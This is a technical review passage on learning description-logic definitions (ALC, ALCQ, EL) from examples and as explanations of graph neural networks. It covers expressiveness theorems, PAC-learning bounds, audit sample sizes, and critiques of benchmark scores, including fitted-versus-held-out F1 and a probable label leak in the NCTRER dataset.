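A definition may need a threshold, such as height ≥ 1.85, and there are infinitely many to choose from. OCEL sorts the recorded values and tries a fixed number of thresholds at regular intervals, each midway between two neighbouring values, so its search is incomplete. EvoLearner chooses the threshold that reduces entropy most, and LYRA adopts this method. If four compounds have charges of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 and only the last two are toxic, a threshold between 0.2 and 0.7 lowers the entropy from 1 to 0, while one between 0.1 and 0.2 lowers it only to 0.69.

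Some other learners can't use numbers in their definitions. tDL can't express "taller than 1.80 m", and Demir and colleagues expect it to do poorly when the true definition needs a number. NCES writes expressions in ALC, which has neither numeric thresholds nor counting, while ROCES uses a richer logic that has both.

Missing facts affect every method. If nobody had recorded that Anna is Julia's child, ∃parentOf.Female would no longer cover Julia, and a refinement search that allows no noise would reject the correct definition. It might instead return ∃parentOf.(Female ⊔ ∃parentOf.⊤), "has a child who is female or a parent". That expression fits all six people; it covers Julia because her son John is a parent. A random walk can't follow an unrecorded relation either. Demir and colleagues say tDL fills in missing facts, but the table they define has only ones and zeros, so a missing fact is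 recorded the same way as a false one.

The open-world reading also makes definitions with "only" hard to learn, since a reasoner can rarely prove that any individual fits them. To get around this, Lehmann and Hitzler used an approximate reasoner that treats the records as complete (the closed-world reading) and keeps earlier answers in memory. It cut the time for learning the definition of a straight in poker from about 20 seconds to 1.5 seconds. Standard reasoners were far too slow for the cancer data, so Lehmann and Hitzler used the approximate one throughout. NCES also uses the closed-world reading to compute the members of its training expressions.

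### Checking the result without the search

Nobody can follow how the nearly one million weights of an NCES network arrive at an expression, but anyone with the knowledge base and the examples can test the result. They can use a reasoner to check whether the definition covers each positive example and excludes each negative one. The archivist's problem takes six such queries, whichever learner produced the answer. When NCES wrote Fluorine-92 in place of Fluorine, this test showed that the definition still separated the positive examples from the negative ones.

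Abdulmaqsod and colleagues also track the gap between the belief LYRA's agents assign to an option and the highest plausibility they could assign it, and present a shrinking gap as a gain in interpretability. Tracking this gap can help a developer find faults in the search, but it doesn't show whether the finished definition is correct.

The check depends on the reasoner. Lehmann and Hitzler's approximate reasoner does not guarantee correct or complete answers, and a definition that passes under the closed-world reading can fail under the open-world one. An auditor therefore has to check the definition under the reading in which it will later be applied.

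A failed search is much harder to check. CELOE stopped at ¬Hydrogen although a definition with a perfect fit existed, and its answer did not indicate this. Evolutionary and neural learners also don't show whether a better definition was available. Popper can establish that no smaller program in its language fits, because it rules out the smaller ones first. A failed search justifies concluding that a category has no short definition only if the search was exhaustive in this way.

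## What theory says a logical definition can capture and what can be learned

Even the best learner can fail to find a definition of a network, because the language may have no expression that matches the network, or the examples may not rule out enough of the other expressions.

### Graph neural networks and ALCQ

A basic graph neural network (GNN) gives each node v a list of numbers x_v, which at first records only the node's labels, such as Carbon or Oxygen. Each layer then computes a new list,

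x_v′ = COM(x_v, AGG({x_u : u is a neighbour of v})),

where AGG combines the neighbours' lists into one, for example by adding them up, and COM merges the result with the node's own list. After the last layer, a threshold turns x_v into a yes or a no.

*The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) compares GNNs with graded modal logic, which is ALCQ in another notation. It proves that for every ALCQ expression, some GNN gives the same answer on every node of every graph. The construction reserves one number in each node's list for each part of the expression and computes the smallest parts first. An example is Carbon ⊓ ≥2 bond.Oxygen, which describes a carbon atom bonded to at least two oxygen atoms. The construction uses a function clip(z), which returns 0 if z is below 0, 1 if z is above 1, and z otherwise.

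1. The first two numbers record whether the atom is carbon and whether it is oxygen.
2. The third is clip(number of oxygen neighbours − 1), which is 1 for two or more oxygen neighbours and 0 otherwise.
3. The fourth is clip(first + third − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1.

The fourth number is 1 for the carbon atom in formic acid, which has two oxygen neighbours, and 0 for the carbon atom in methanol, which has only one.

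Conversely, if a GNN computes a classifier that first-order logic can define, then ALCQ can define it too. Because of this condition, Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025) call the relationship asymmetric in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) notes that a slightly weaker condition is enough, namely that monadic second-order logic, which can also quantify over sets of nodes, can define the classifier. But some very simple networks compute classifiers that even this logic cannot define.

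A single-layer network can flag an account if at least half of the accounts it pays are fraudulent, by averaging their fraud labels and checking whether the result is at least 0.5. Morris and Horrocks (2025) point out in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* that no first-order formula defines such a classifier. For ALCQ class expressions, a short argument shows why. Suppose an expression matched the network and contained no number above 10. Compare an account that pays 20 fraudulent and 20 honest accounts with one that pays 20 fraudulent and 21 honest ones, where the accounts they pay make no payments themselves. Each test in the expression checks whether an account pays at least, or at most, a given number of accounts of some kind. With limits of 10 or less, every test gives the same result for both accounts, so the expression must treat them alike, but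 the network flags only the first. An expression with larger numbers fails in the same way on larger groups.

*The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) has a similar example, a node with twice as many neighbours of one kind as of another.

A limit on the number of neighbours removes the problem. For accounts that pay between one and four others, this expression matches the network exactly:

(≤0 pays.¬Fraud) ⊔ (≥1 pays.Fraud ⊓ ≤1 pays.¬Fraud) ⊔ (≥2 pays.Fraud ⊓ ≤2 pays.¬Fraud).

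With a limit of 1,000 instead of four, the same pattern has 501 parts. Schönherr and Lutz (2025), in *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation*, proved more generally that, on graphs of any one fixed size, ALCQ can define anything that can be computed by a network that sums the features of each node's neighbours. The summary below combines this result with those of Cuenca Grau and colleagues.

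| How the network combines neighbours | Graphs of any size | Graphs of one fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | exactly ALC | exactly ALC |
| Counting, but only up to some k | exactly ALCQ | exactly ALCQ |
| Sum | ALCQ and more | exactly ALCQ |
| Mean | part of ALC, and some ratio tests | exactly ALC with ratio tests |

A ratio test checks whether at least a given fraction of the neighbours belong to a class. The entry for the mean on graphs of any size assumes a continuous COM and a threshold at the end, which most real networks have. Under these assumptions, a network that uses the mean can't compute ALC expressions that mix "some" and "only" in certain ways.

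An exact definition may exist but be useless to a reader. Cuenca Grau and colleagues bound the number of different lists that a network with capped counting can produce. With two yes-or-no labels and a cap of one, the bound is 4 at the start, 64 after one layer, and 64 × 2⁶⁴ (about 10²¹) after two. These are worst cases, but the theory does not guarantee that a trained network will stay far below them.

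Networks are also limited by distance. Information travels one step per layer, so a node's classification by a network with L layers cannot depend on anything more than L steps away. Barceló and colleagues give the example of the classifier "red, in a graph that contains a green node". In a chain of L + 2 red nodes, turning the last node green should change the answer for the first, but the network's answer stays the same. Many networks therefore add a readout, which combines the lists of all nodes in the graph. In a test on line-shaped graphs with a similar rule, a network with one readout layer classified every test node correctly. A network with seven ordinary layers classified 89% correctly, compared with about 80% for answering "no" everywhere.

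These theorems concern what some choice of weights can represent, and training may not find those weights. On the hardest formula Barceló and colleagues tried, the best readout network reached only 80% accuracy on test graphs of sizes seen in training, although some weights compute the formula perfectly. Readouts also let a network express properties that ALCQ cannot, since a class expression can only follow relations outwards from one individual. Barceló and colleagues asked whether first-order logic with two variables and counting (C2) matches what readout networks can express. Hauke and Wałęga (2025), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, proved that the networks can express more.

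A richer language can narrow the gap. *A Logic for Reasoning About Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (2024) introduces a logic, K#, that is more expressive than graded modal logic, and shows how to build a GNN for each of its formulas. Explainers in practice have tended to go the other way. Köhler and Heindorf (2024), in *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, cite the link to ALCQ but search only EL. Their own motivating example is an asset account that is fraudulent if it pays at least two business or private accounts that in turn pay a criminal:

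Asset ⊓ ≥2 pays.((Business ⊔ Private) ⊓ ∃pays.Criminal).

EL has neither "or" nor counting. The paper's EL definition requires one business account and one private account, so it misses anyone who launders money through two business accounts.

### Which examples a language can separate

Suppose the vocabulary consists of Doctor and hasChild, and the records are complete. Ruth has one child, a doctor. Sam has two children, only one of whom is a doctor. Is there an expression that covers Ruth and excludes Sam?

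For EL, ten Cate, Funk and colleagues (2023), in *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts*, use a standard test called simulation. Individual b simulates individual a if b belongs to every class that a belongs to and, for each partner of a in some role, b has a partner in the same role that simulates it. Every EL expression that holds for a then holds for b. Sam simulates Ruth because his doctor child simulates hers. Ruth also simulates Sam because her one child simulates both of his, including the second, who belongs to no class and is simulated by any child. So no EL expression can distinguish them. ALC can, because ∀hasChild.Doctor holds for Ruth and not for Sam. If both of Sam's children were doctors, ALC could not distinguish them either, but ALCQ could by counting children with ≥2 hasChild.⊤.

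ALC can separate a set of positive examples from a set of negatives if it can separate each positive from each negative. For each positive, the expressions that separate it from the negatives can be joined with "and". Joining the results with "or" gives an expression that covers every positive and no negative. EL has no "or", so it needs a single expression without "or" that covers all the positives. For example, if one positive is only a doctor, another is only a teacher and the negative is neither, EL can separate each positive from the negative, but no single EL expression covers both positives and excludes the negative.

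The richer logic thus makes it easier to decide whether any fit exists. *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* notes that this takes polynomial time when the language has both "and" and "or". But deciding whether a fit of size at most k exists is NP-complete for ALC and for every fragment of it with "some" or "only", even with one positive and one negative example. Unless P = NP, any method that always finds the shortest definition will sometimes be very slow.

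Even deciding whether a separating definition exists is hard when records are incomplete and the knowledge base contains general statements about classes. *Logical Separability of Incomplete Data under Ontologies* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for ALC with inverse roles, which can follow a relation backwards. The usual condition in concept learning is that the knowledge base must not entail that a negative example fits the definition, and this makes the problem NExpTime-complete. If the knowledge base must instead entail that each negative example falls outside the definition, the problem is ExpTime-complete. Both versions take at least exponential time in the worst case, and the usual condition appears to be harder. For first-order logic with two variables, the problem is undecidable under the usual condition, so no learner can both stop on every input and find a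 formula whenever one exists.

An auditor may also want to know whether a definition can separate the yes cases from the no cases without mentioning some feature, such as a person's nationality. *Separating Data Examples by Description Logic Concepts with Restricted Signatures* (2021) studies this version of the problem, in which the definition may use only part of the vocabulary.

When a basic GNN labels a finite dataset, some ALCQ expression matches those labels with 100% fidelity. Any such network gives the same answer for two nodes that satisfy the same ALCQ expressions, so for each pair of a positive and a negative, some ALCQ expression is true of the positive and false of the negative. This holds even for the network that flags accounts by majority, although no ALCQ expression matches that network on all graphs.

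### Learning from random examples

Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the usual theory of how well a learned expression generalizes to new cases. It assumes a probability distribution over cases and a target expression that labels them. The error of a learned expression is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a case drawn from the distribution. Given enough examples, a PAC learner must return an expression with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution and the target.

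Bounded fitting meets this standard with few examples. It looks for a fit of size 1, then of size 2, and so on, and returns the first it finds. Ten Cate, Funk and colleagues proved that the number of examples it needs grows no faster than

(1/ε) · log(1/ε) · log(1/δ) · log|Σ| · s,

where |Σ| is the number of names in the vocabulary and s is the size of the target. The result covers any description logic. Their program SPELL applies the method to EL. In a test on data about films and famous people, its definitions had a median accuracy of 80% after 5 examples and 98% after 45.

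The obstacle to learning is computing time. EL has no polynomial-time PAC learner unless NP = RP, which few computer scientists believe. For ALC, such a learner could be used to break RSA encryption quickly, according to *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC*.

A perfect fit does not guarantee good generalisation from a reasonable number of examples. Both works on bounded fitting prove that, in EL and ALC, learners lose this guarantee if they always return the most specific fit, the most general fit or the fit with the least nesting. Minimising nesting can reward memorisation, even though it seems a sensible way to prefer simple rules. Suppose every case has a random code, which is a chain of 20 links that are each of type r or type s. Each case also has a chain of t-links, which is 21 links long in positive cases and 20 in negative ones. The correct rule, "has a t-chain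 of 21 links", needs 21 nested quantifiers. A learner that minimises nesting can instead list the codes of the positives it has seen, which needs only 20. There are about a million codes, so a sample of 100 cases will rarely contain the same code twice, and the list will usually fit the whole sample. But no expression with 20 levels can detect the last t-link, so for each code it gives the positive and the negative case the same answer and is wrong on half of all cases.

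Some forms of refinement search have this guarantee and others don't. Ten Cate, Funk and colleagues analysed two simple versions for EL that differ only in which specialisations they consider at each step. The version that considers only the nearest specialisations returns the most general fit and lacks the guarantee, while the version that considers any specialisation up to a size limit has it. Real systems add so many heuristics that nobody has established whether they have the guarantee, although DL-Learner's EL learner did about as well as SPELL in the film test.

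### Questions to an oracle

A learner that can make queries has an advantage over one that only receives random examples. Dana Angluin's theory of exact learning allows two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether an individual chosen by the learner belongs to the target. An equivalence query checks whether the learner's proposed expression is correct and returns a counterexample if it is not. With both kinds, learners can identify EL expressions exactly in polynomial time.

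Membership queries alone can work only if some finite set of labelled examples rules out every expression but the target. Ten Cate, Koudijs and Ozaki (2024), in *On the Power and Limitations of Examples for Description Logic Concepts*, illustrate this with the e-bike, Bicycle ⊓ ∃contains.Battery. Three examples are enough in EL: a bicycle with a battery as the positive, and a car with a battery and a bicycle with only a basket as the negatives. ALC needs more than these three, because Bicycle ⊓ ¬∃contains.Basket also fits them. They proved that such a set exists for every EL concept but not, in general, for ALC or ALCQ concepts.

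ALC fails because no finite number of questions can single out the target. Suppose the target is Doctor and a learner has asked finitely many questions. Let m be larger than the longest finite line of descendants in any of them. ALC can state the expression "a doctor, or anyone whose longest line of descendants has exactly m generations", which gives the same answers as Doctor to every question so far. If the target is a network with L layers that takes maximums, the learner can ignore exceptions more than L steps away. That leaves a finite but potentially astronomical number of expressions.

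A trained network can serve as an oracle for membership queries, since an auditor can run it on any graph, real or invented. Suppose the network classifies a bicycle with a battery and a basket as an e-bike. The auditor can delete one fact at a time and run the network again. If the answer changes without the battery but not without the basket, the auditor includes the battery in the definition but not the basket. However, invented graphs may look nothing like the training data, so the network's behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

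Equivalence queries are much harder to answer for a network. Answering one requires proving that the rule and the network agree on every possible graph, or finding a graph on which they differ. As with soundness, no number of agreeing runs is enough, although for some kinds of network a proof from the weights can settle part of the question. The usual substitute is to compare the rule with the network on a batch of random cases. Any disagreement serves as the counterexample, and if there is none, the learner accepts the rule as probably approximately correct (PAC). This turns an exact learner into a PAC learner that can also use membership queries. The guarantee still assumes that the target has a definition in the learner's language. If it does not, as with the majority network, an exact learner could keep receiving counterexamples forever.

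### What agreement on a sample is worth

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that for any classifier and any finite dataset, some decision tree gives the same answers as the classifier on the whole dataset. Such a tree can be built by splitting the data until the classifier gives the same answer for every case in a leaf. A tree can therefore agree perfectly with a network on the cases used to build the tree, whatever the network has learned.

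One of their small examples shows how badly this can mislead. A classifier answers 1 if exactly one of two features is present.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Classifier | Tree that asks only about feature 2 | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

The tree agrees with the classifier on both cases in the dataset and disagrees on the other two possible cases. With 16 yes-or-no features there are 65,536 possible cases, so a tree that matches the classifier on a dataset of 100 distinct cases could still disagree with it on the other 65,436.

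Fresh cases are much better evidence. Suppose the rule and the network disagree on more than 5% of the population. The chance that n independent random cases show no disagreement is then below 0.95ⁿ. To bring this down to 5%, n must satisfy

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

If 59 random cases show no disagreement, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%. A bound of 1% takes 299 cases, and a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995. An auditor who wants to allow for a few disagreements should fix the number of cases in advance:

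| Disagreements allowed | Cases needed for a 5% bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

An auditor who uses the same cases to choose the rule needs more of them, because among a million bad candidates some will probably pass 59 tests by luck. To keep the chance that any of them passes below 5%, n must satisfy 1,000,000 × 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes 328 cases. Short definitions generalise because there are fewer candidates to rule out. With 100 symbols there are at most 100⁵ expressions of five symbols, and 508 cases are enough to keep the chance that any bad one passes below 5%. Expressions of ten symbols need 957 cases. The number of cases needed grows linearly with the length of the expression, as in the formula for bounded fitting.

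These bounds hold only for the distribution the cases were drawn from. Suppose 1% of the molecules in a company's archive contain bromine, and the rule disagrees with the network on all of those molecules and no others. The overall rate of disagreement is 1%, well within the 5% bound, and a random sample of 59 molecules has a 55% chance of containing none with bromine. If the company then starts a project where half the molecules contain bromine, the rule will disagree with the network on half of them.

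## Benchmark accuracy of definitions learned from labelled data

An auditor who considers replacing a network with a learned definition needs to know how well the definition predicts the labels of new cases. Many published scores instead measure how well a definition fits the examples it was learned from, which is an easier test.

### Fitted and held-out scores

Demir and colleagues measured both for tDL, their decision-tree learner, and for five other learners. The Family dataset has 18 problems about 202 people, such as defining "aunt". The Mutagenesis and Carcinogenesis datasets have one problem each, recognising compounds that cause mutations and cancer respectively. Every learner had a limit of 30 seconds per problem, but some ran slightly over because they checked the elapsed time only occasionally.

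In the first experiment, the F1 scores were measured on the same examples the definitions were learned from. The second experiment used ten-fold cross-validation, in which the examples are split into ten parts and each part is used once to test a definition learned from the other nine.

| Learner | Carcinogenesis, fitted | Carcinogenesis, held out | Mutagenesis, fitted | Mutagenesis, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
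| OCEL | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.916 | 0.918 |
| CELOE | 0.734 | 0.701 | 0.916 | 0.918 |
| EvoLearner | 0.807 | 0.707 | 0.980 | 0.742 |
| DRILL | 0.705 | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.704 |
| NCES | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.704 | 0.704 |
| tDL | 0.973 | 0.747 | 0.919 | 0.855 |

On carcinogenicity, tDL scores 0.973 on the data it was fitted to and 0.747 on held-out compounds, which is still the best held-out score of the six learners, though not by much. On Mutagenesis, the ranking changes between fitted and held-out scores. EvoLearner has the best fitted score but one of the worst held-out scores, while OCEL and CELOE score 0.918 on both, above tDL's held-out 0.855.

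One likely reason for tDL's losses is that its expressions can name individuals. An atom belongs to only one compound, so an expression that requires a particular atom is true of one training compound and false of every new one. A tree with enough of these expressions can classify its training data almost perfectly without capturing any chemistry. CELOE favours short expressions, so it has little room to list exceptions.

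Demir and colleagues found that EvoLearner's performance degrades unless the program reloads the knowledge base from disk before each problem. It solved all 18 Family problems perfectly with reloading, but its average fitted F1 was only 0.817 without it. Its cross-validated Family average of 0.741 is probably low for the same reason, since the running times in that test are too short to include reloading. The fault may also have lowered EvoLearner's held-out scores on the chemical data.

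The average scores don't show how easy most of the Family problems are. For 11 of the 18, the knowledge base already has a class with the right members, so a learner only has to search the list of class names. The other seven distinguish the methods better. On held-out examples, tDL scored 1.000 on aunts, 0.986 on uncles and 0.956 on cousins, compared with 0.855, 0.891 and 0.789 for CELOE. CELOE scored 1.000 on great-grandfathers, great-grandmothers and great-grandsons, compared with between 0.862 and 0.913 for tDL. Definitions of these three relationships need several steps along the parent relation, and the basic version of tDL searches only one step away.

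### Saying yes to everything

With P positives and N negatives, the empty definition ⊤, which classifies every compound as carcinogenic, has

F1 = 2P / (2P + N).

The *Carcinogenesis* page in the Czech Technical University's collection of relational datasets lists 182 positive and 148 negative tests. With these counts, ⊤ has an F1 of 364/512, or 0.711.

The concept learners use an OWL version, whose counts may differ slightly. According to *Improving rule mining via embedding-based link prediction* (2024), DL-Learner's parser produced this version from the original logic program, and some of its compounds have no label. ⊤ would match DRILL's held-out score of 0.704 if 54.3% of the labelled compounds were carcinogenic. The carcinogenic share in CTU's version is 55.2%.

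Five of the six learners have held-out scores between 0.701 and 0.714, so by this measure they do no better than ⊤. In the LYRA study, DRILL and CELOE both score 0.70 on Carcinogenesis with expressions of length one. An expression of that length is either ⊤ or a single class name, and 0.70 is the score expected from a class that contains every compound, which is easy to read but carries no information about cancer.

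F1 ignores correct "no" answers, so a score near 0.70 does not by itself prove that a rule is worthless. With 54.3% positives, a rule with an F1 of 0.704 can have an accuracy anywhere from 54%, if it always answers "yes", to 75%, if all its "yes" answers are correct. For tDL's F1 of 0.747, the range is about 63% to 78%. So tDL learned something about carcinogens, and probably more than its lead of 0.04 over ⊤ suggests.

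Accuracy would have been more informative here, and an older test used it. The DL-Learner project page reports 67.4% accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation for refinement search on Carcinogenesis, compared with 54.8% to 64.5% for several ILP systems. The search took 178 seconds per fold on a slower computer, about six times the limit that Demir and colleagues set, so some of tDL's advantage over OCEL and CELOE may come from the time limit. The 67.4% is slightly inflated because the developers tried several noise settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-validation error. The standard deviation across folds was 7.9 points. If F1 varies about as much, ten folds are too few to reliably distinguish tDL's 0.747 from NCES's 0.714.

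DL-Learner's definition from the full dataset is right on 72% of the compounds it learned from. In words, a compound is carcinogenic if it contains none of four listed atom types and either

- has at least three halide structures, not counting one subtype, or
- has a positive Ames test (a test for mutations in bacteria) and at least five bonds that are not of type 7.

A toxicologist can assess this clause by clause. The Ames test is a plausible indicator, and both the test and the halide groups appeared in several runs. The four excluded atom types, which include one type of titanium and two of phosphorus, look more like exceptions for a few training compounds.

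### The LYRA comparison

Abdulmaqsod and colleagues compared LYRA with three other learners on eight datasets and ran each learner five times with different random seeds. Seven of the datasets come from SML-Bench, a benchmark collection for learners that use structured background knowledge, and the eighth is DBpedia. Each result is the average F1, followed by the average expression length in brackets.

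| Dataset | LYRA | EvoLearner | DRILL | CELOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.98 (8.0) | error | 0.85 (1.0) | error |
| NCTRER | 0.97 (5.0) | 1.00 (8.5) | 0.45 (1.0) | 0.80 (3.0) |
| Mutagenesis | 1.00 (5.3) | 1.00 (3.0) | 0.45 (1.0) | 0.45 (1.0) |
| Suramin | 0.67 (4.0) | 0.60 (6.0) | 0.56 (1.0) | 0.55 (1.0) |
| Hepatitis | 0.66 (3.0) | 0.53 (3.7) | 0.56 (1.0) | 0.58 (1.0) |
| Carcinogenesis | 0.72 (4.0) | 0.69 (5.5) | 0.70 (1.0) | 0.70 (1.0) |
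| Mammographic | 0.78 (3.0) | 0.72 (3.0) | 0.63 (1.0) | 0.63 (1.0) |
| Animals | 1.00 (1.0) | error | 0.80 (1.0) | 0.80 (1.0) |

These are almost certainly fitted scores. The paper describes no division into training and test examples, and LYRA's agents receive the F1 of each expression as part of their reward. LYRA's 0.72 on Carcinogenesis is therefore comparable to tDL's 0.973, not to its 0.747. A fitted score of 0.72 is barely above the score of ⊤, and the paper gives a standard deviation of 0.2 for it, ten times LYRA's lead over CELOE. (On the other datasets LYRA's deviation is at most 0.02, so this may be a misprint.)

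In the table reported by Abdulmaqsod and colleagues, LYRA leads on six of the eight datasets, ties with EvoLearner on Mutagenesis and loses to EvoLearner on NCTRER. On two of the six, EvoLearner has no score because it stopped with an error. They write, however, that LYRA outperforms the other learners on seven datasets and matches the best of them on the eighth.

They also report that LYRA's lead is statistically significant in seven of eight cases, using one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank tests that pair the runs by seed. With five pairs, the smallest p-value an exact test can give is 1/2⁵, or 0.031. The Holm correction for three baselines multiplies that by three, giving 0.094, which is above the 0.05 threshold. The reported significance must therefore come from an approximate version of the test or a different grouping of the runs. Either way, a new seed repeats the search on the same examples,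 so the test cannot show whether the definitions hold for new examples.

In this comparison, LYRA often found a better fit than DRILL and CELOE did in the same software, but those two were weak baselines because they returned single symbols on almost every dataset.

### A leaked answer in NCTRER

NCTRER contains 232 chemicals that a US government laboratory tested for binding to the estrogen receptor. EvoLearner scored 1.00 on it and LYRA scored 0.97, so estrogen binding seems to have a short and nearly exact definition.

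An expression that Abdulmaqsod and colleagues print to illustrate LYRA's workings suggests a different explanation. It starts with Molecule ⊓ (∃ActivityScore_NCTRER and then trails off. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the data with documentation, and EPA's *DSSTox Field Definition File* (2008) gives the possible values of this property:

- 0 for an inactive chemical
- 5 for an inconclusive result
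- 20 to 100 for an active chemical, depending on how strongly it binds

The score thus summarizes the laboratory result. EPA's *SDF Download Page* (2008) lists it among the "summary activity fields" new to that version. If the benchmark's labels follow EPA's categories, "has an activity score of at least 20" identifies the active chemicals perfectly. That rule is useless for prediction, though, because nobody knows a chemical's score before testing it. EvoLearner and LYRA choose thresholds by entropy, so they would find this threshold immediately.

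The benchmark may define its labels in some other way, and the finished definitions may not contain the property, since the printed expression illustrates a step in the construction. The scores still make a leak likely. EPA counts 131 active and 101 inactive chemicals, which gives ⊤ an F1 of 0.72. A phenolic ring, which EPA calls usually necessary for binding, occurs in 112 of the 136 chemicals that bind at least slightly and in 25 that do not bind. A rule that requires only this ring has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.82. CELOE's 0.80 is in the range expected from real chemistry, but a score of 1.00 is above that range.

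An opaque model with access to the same property would probably also score close to 1.00, but an auditor could not tell why from the score. A careful reader who sees the name ActivityScore in a written definition will look it up. The auditor can then remove the property from the vocabulary, rerun the learner and see how much the score drops.

But a readable rule exposes a leak only to a reader who thinks to look for one. Abdulmaqsod and colleagues printed the property without comment and counted NCTRER among their benchmark results. Other leaks can be harder to spot from the property's name. The same EPA file has a field called F6_OtherKeyFeatures, which records whether a molecule has certain structural features that matter for binding. EPA gives no definitive rules for it and notes that the values "usually are implied by ERB activity" (ERB is estrogen receptor binding). A definition that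 used this field would appear to describe chemical structure but would partly copy the activity label it was meant to predict.

### Opaque models on the same compounds

Neither Demir and colleagues nor Abdulmaqsod and colleagues includes an opaque classifier trained on the labels alone. DRILL, NCES and LYRA use neural networks only to find an expression. Srinivasan, Muggleton and colleagues made the best-matched comparison in *Theories for mutagenicity* (1996). They tested the ILP system Progol against a neural network, linear regression and a decision tree on identical splits of 230 compounds. Chemists had earlier divided these into 188 compounds that suited linear regression and 42 that did not.

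| Method | Accuracy on 188 compounds | Accuracy on 42 compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always the more common class | 66% | 69% |
| Linear regression | 89% | 67% |
| Neural network | 89% | 69% |
| Decision tree | 88% | 83% |
| Progol with atoms and bonds | 82% | 83% |
| Progol with rings and chemical groups as well | 88% | 83% |

With the richer background knowledge, Progol was right and the network wrong on 16 of the 230 compounds, and the reverse was true on 13, which is no real difference. On the 42 compounds alone, the counts were 7 and 1, but those compounds had been grouped separately because regression on the chemists' features had failed on them, and the network used the same features.

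The network had better inputs than Progol on the 188 compounds. All methods had two general properties of each molecule, its affinity for fat over water and the energy of one of its electron orbitals. The network, the regression and the decision tree also had two features that chemists had designed for this dataset. One of these marks five compounds that had turned out much less active than expected, so it was derived from the labels. Without the two extra features, the network's accuracy fell from 89% to 86%. Progol did not have the marker but still grouped the five compounds with others that have a five-membered ring and an orbital energy of at most −1.145.

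Progol's theory for the 42 compounds was a single rule about a double bond attached to a five-membered aromatic ring. Srinivasan and colleagues describe it as a new structural warning sign for high mutagenicity and suggest a chemical mechanism. The neural network did no better on these compounds than always guessing the more common class. People also supplied Progol with general definitions of rings and chemical groups, which raised its accuracy on the 188 compounds by six points.

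Neural networks have improved greatly since 1996, but that may not help much on datasets this small. *Propositionalization and Embeddings* (2020) tested two newer neural methods, PropStar and PropDRM, and several methods that turn relational data into a table of readable features for an ordinary decision tree. On the 188 compounds, PropStar reached 92%, PropDRM 91% and the best tree 91%. On Carcinogenesis, PropStar reached 66%, PropDRM 63% and the trees between 47% and 62%. The more common class made up 55% of the examples.

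DL-Learner's 67.4% on Carcinogenesis is higher than any of these, but the comparison isn't fair because the tests used different folds and both sets of developers picked their best settings on the data they then reported. Accuracy comparisons across papers are unreliable even for a single method. Wordification, a table-building method, scores 47% on Carcinogenesis with a decision tree in *Propositionalization and Embeddings*, while CTU lists 62% and 80% from two other papers. That spread is wider than the gap between any two methods discussed here.

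Scores reported under the same dataset name may not be comparable. CELOE has a fitted F1 of 0.916 on Mutagenesis in one recent study and 0.45 in the other, although both describe a knowledge base with 14,145 individuals and 86 classes. The two studies probably chose different examples from it. The choice of examples greatly affects F1, since ⊤ scores 0.80 on the 188 compounds and 0.47 on the 42. In work on graph neural networks, the name MUTAG covers two different tasks. *Composition-based Multi-Relational Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) uses both. One is to predict whether a node in a DL-Learner dataset stands for a carcinogenic molecule, and the other is to predict whether each of 188 separate molecular graphs is mutagenic. A graph network's score on "MUTAG" therefore can't be compared with a concept learner's score on Mutagenesis without checking which task it was.

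For molecules, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) finds that graph networks often gain only modestly over models that use a fixed list of chemical substructures, and can lose to them on small datasets. Graph networks do best with large datasets, with pretraining, and when the relevant substructure is missing from the list. A benchmark with a few hundred compounds meets none of these conditions, so a tie there between a logical definition and a network is poor evidence about how they would compare on a large one.

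### The dispute over a trade-off

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, takes the common view that more readable models are generally less accurate. It adds that rule sets, decision trees and linear models often have modest accuracy on complex tasks.

Cynthia Rudin, the best-known critic of this view, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should design readable models from the start, because explaining opaque ones afterwards tends to perpetuate bad practices. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people never try to build a readable model, in some cases because they expect it to be less accurate. If so, the shortage of accurate readable models is partly a result of that expectation and can't count as evidence that readable models are less accurate.

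*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states the position most precisely, finding no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "when one considers the full data science process for turning ...". The qualification matters because people usually refit a model after finding mistakes in the data or features, which is easier when they can read the model. NCTRER is an example, although reading the rule there would first lead to a lower, more realistic score. The same work notes that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be sparse, particularly when it has to be extremely small.

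Later evidence mostly points to a small loss of accuracy from using interpretable models, though the size of the loss varies with the task. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a test by Johansson and colleagues on 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks. Opaque ensembles, which combine many models, were only somewhat more accurate than decision trees and decision lists. The paper also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

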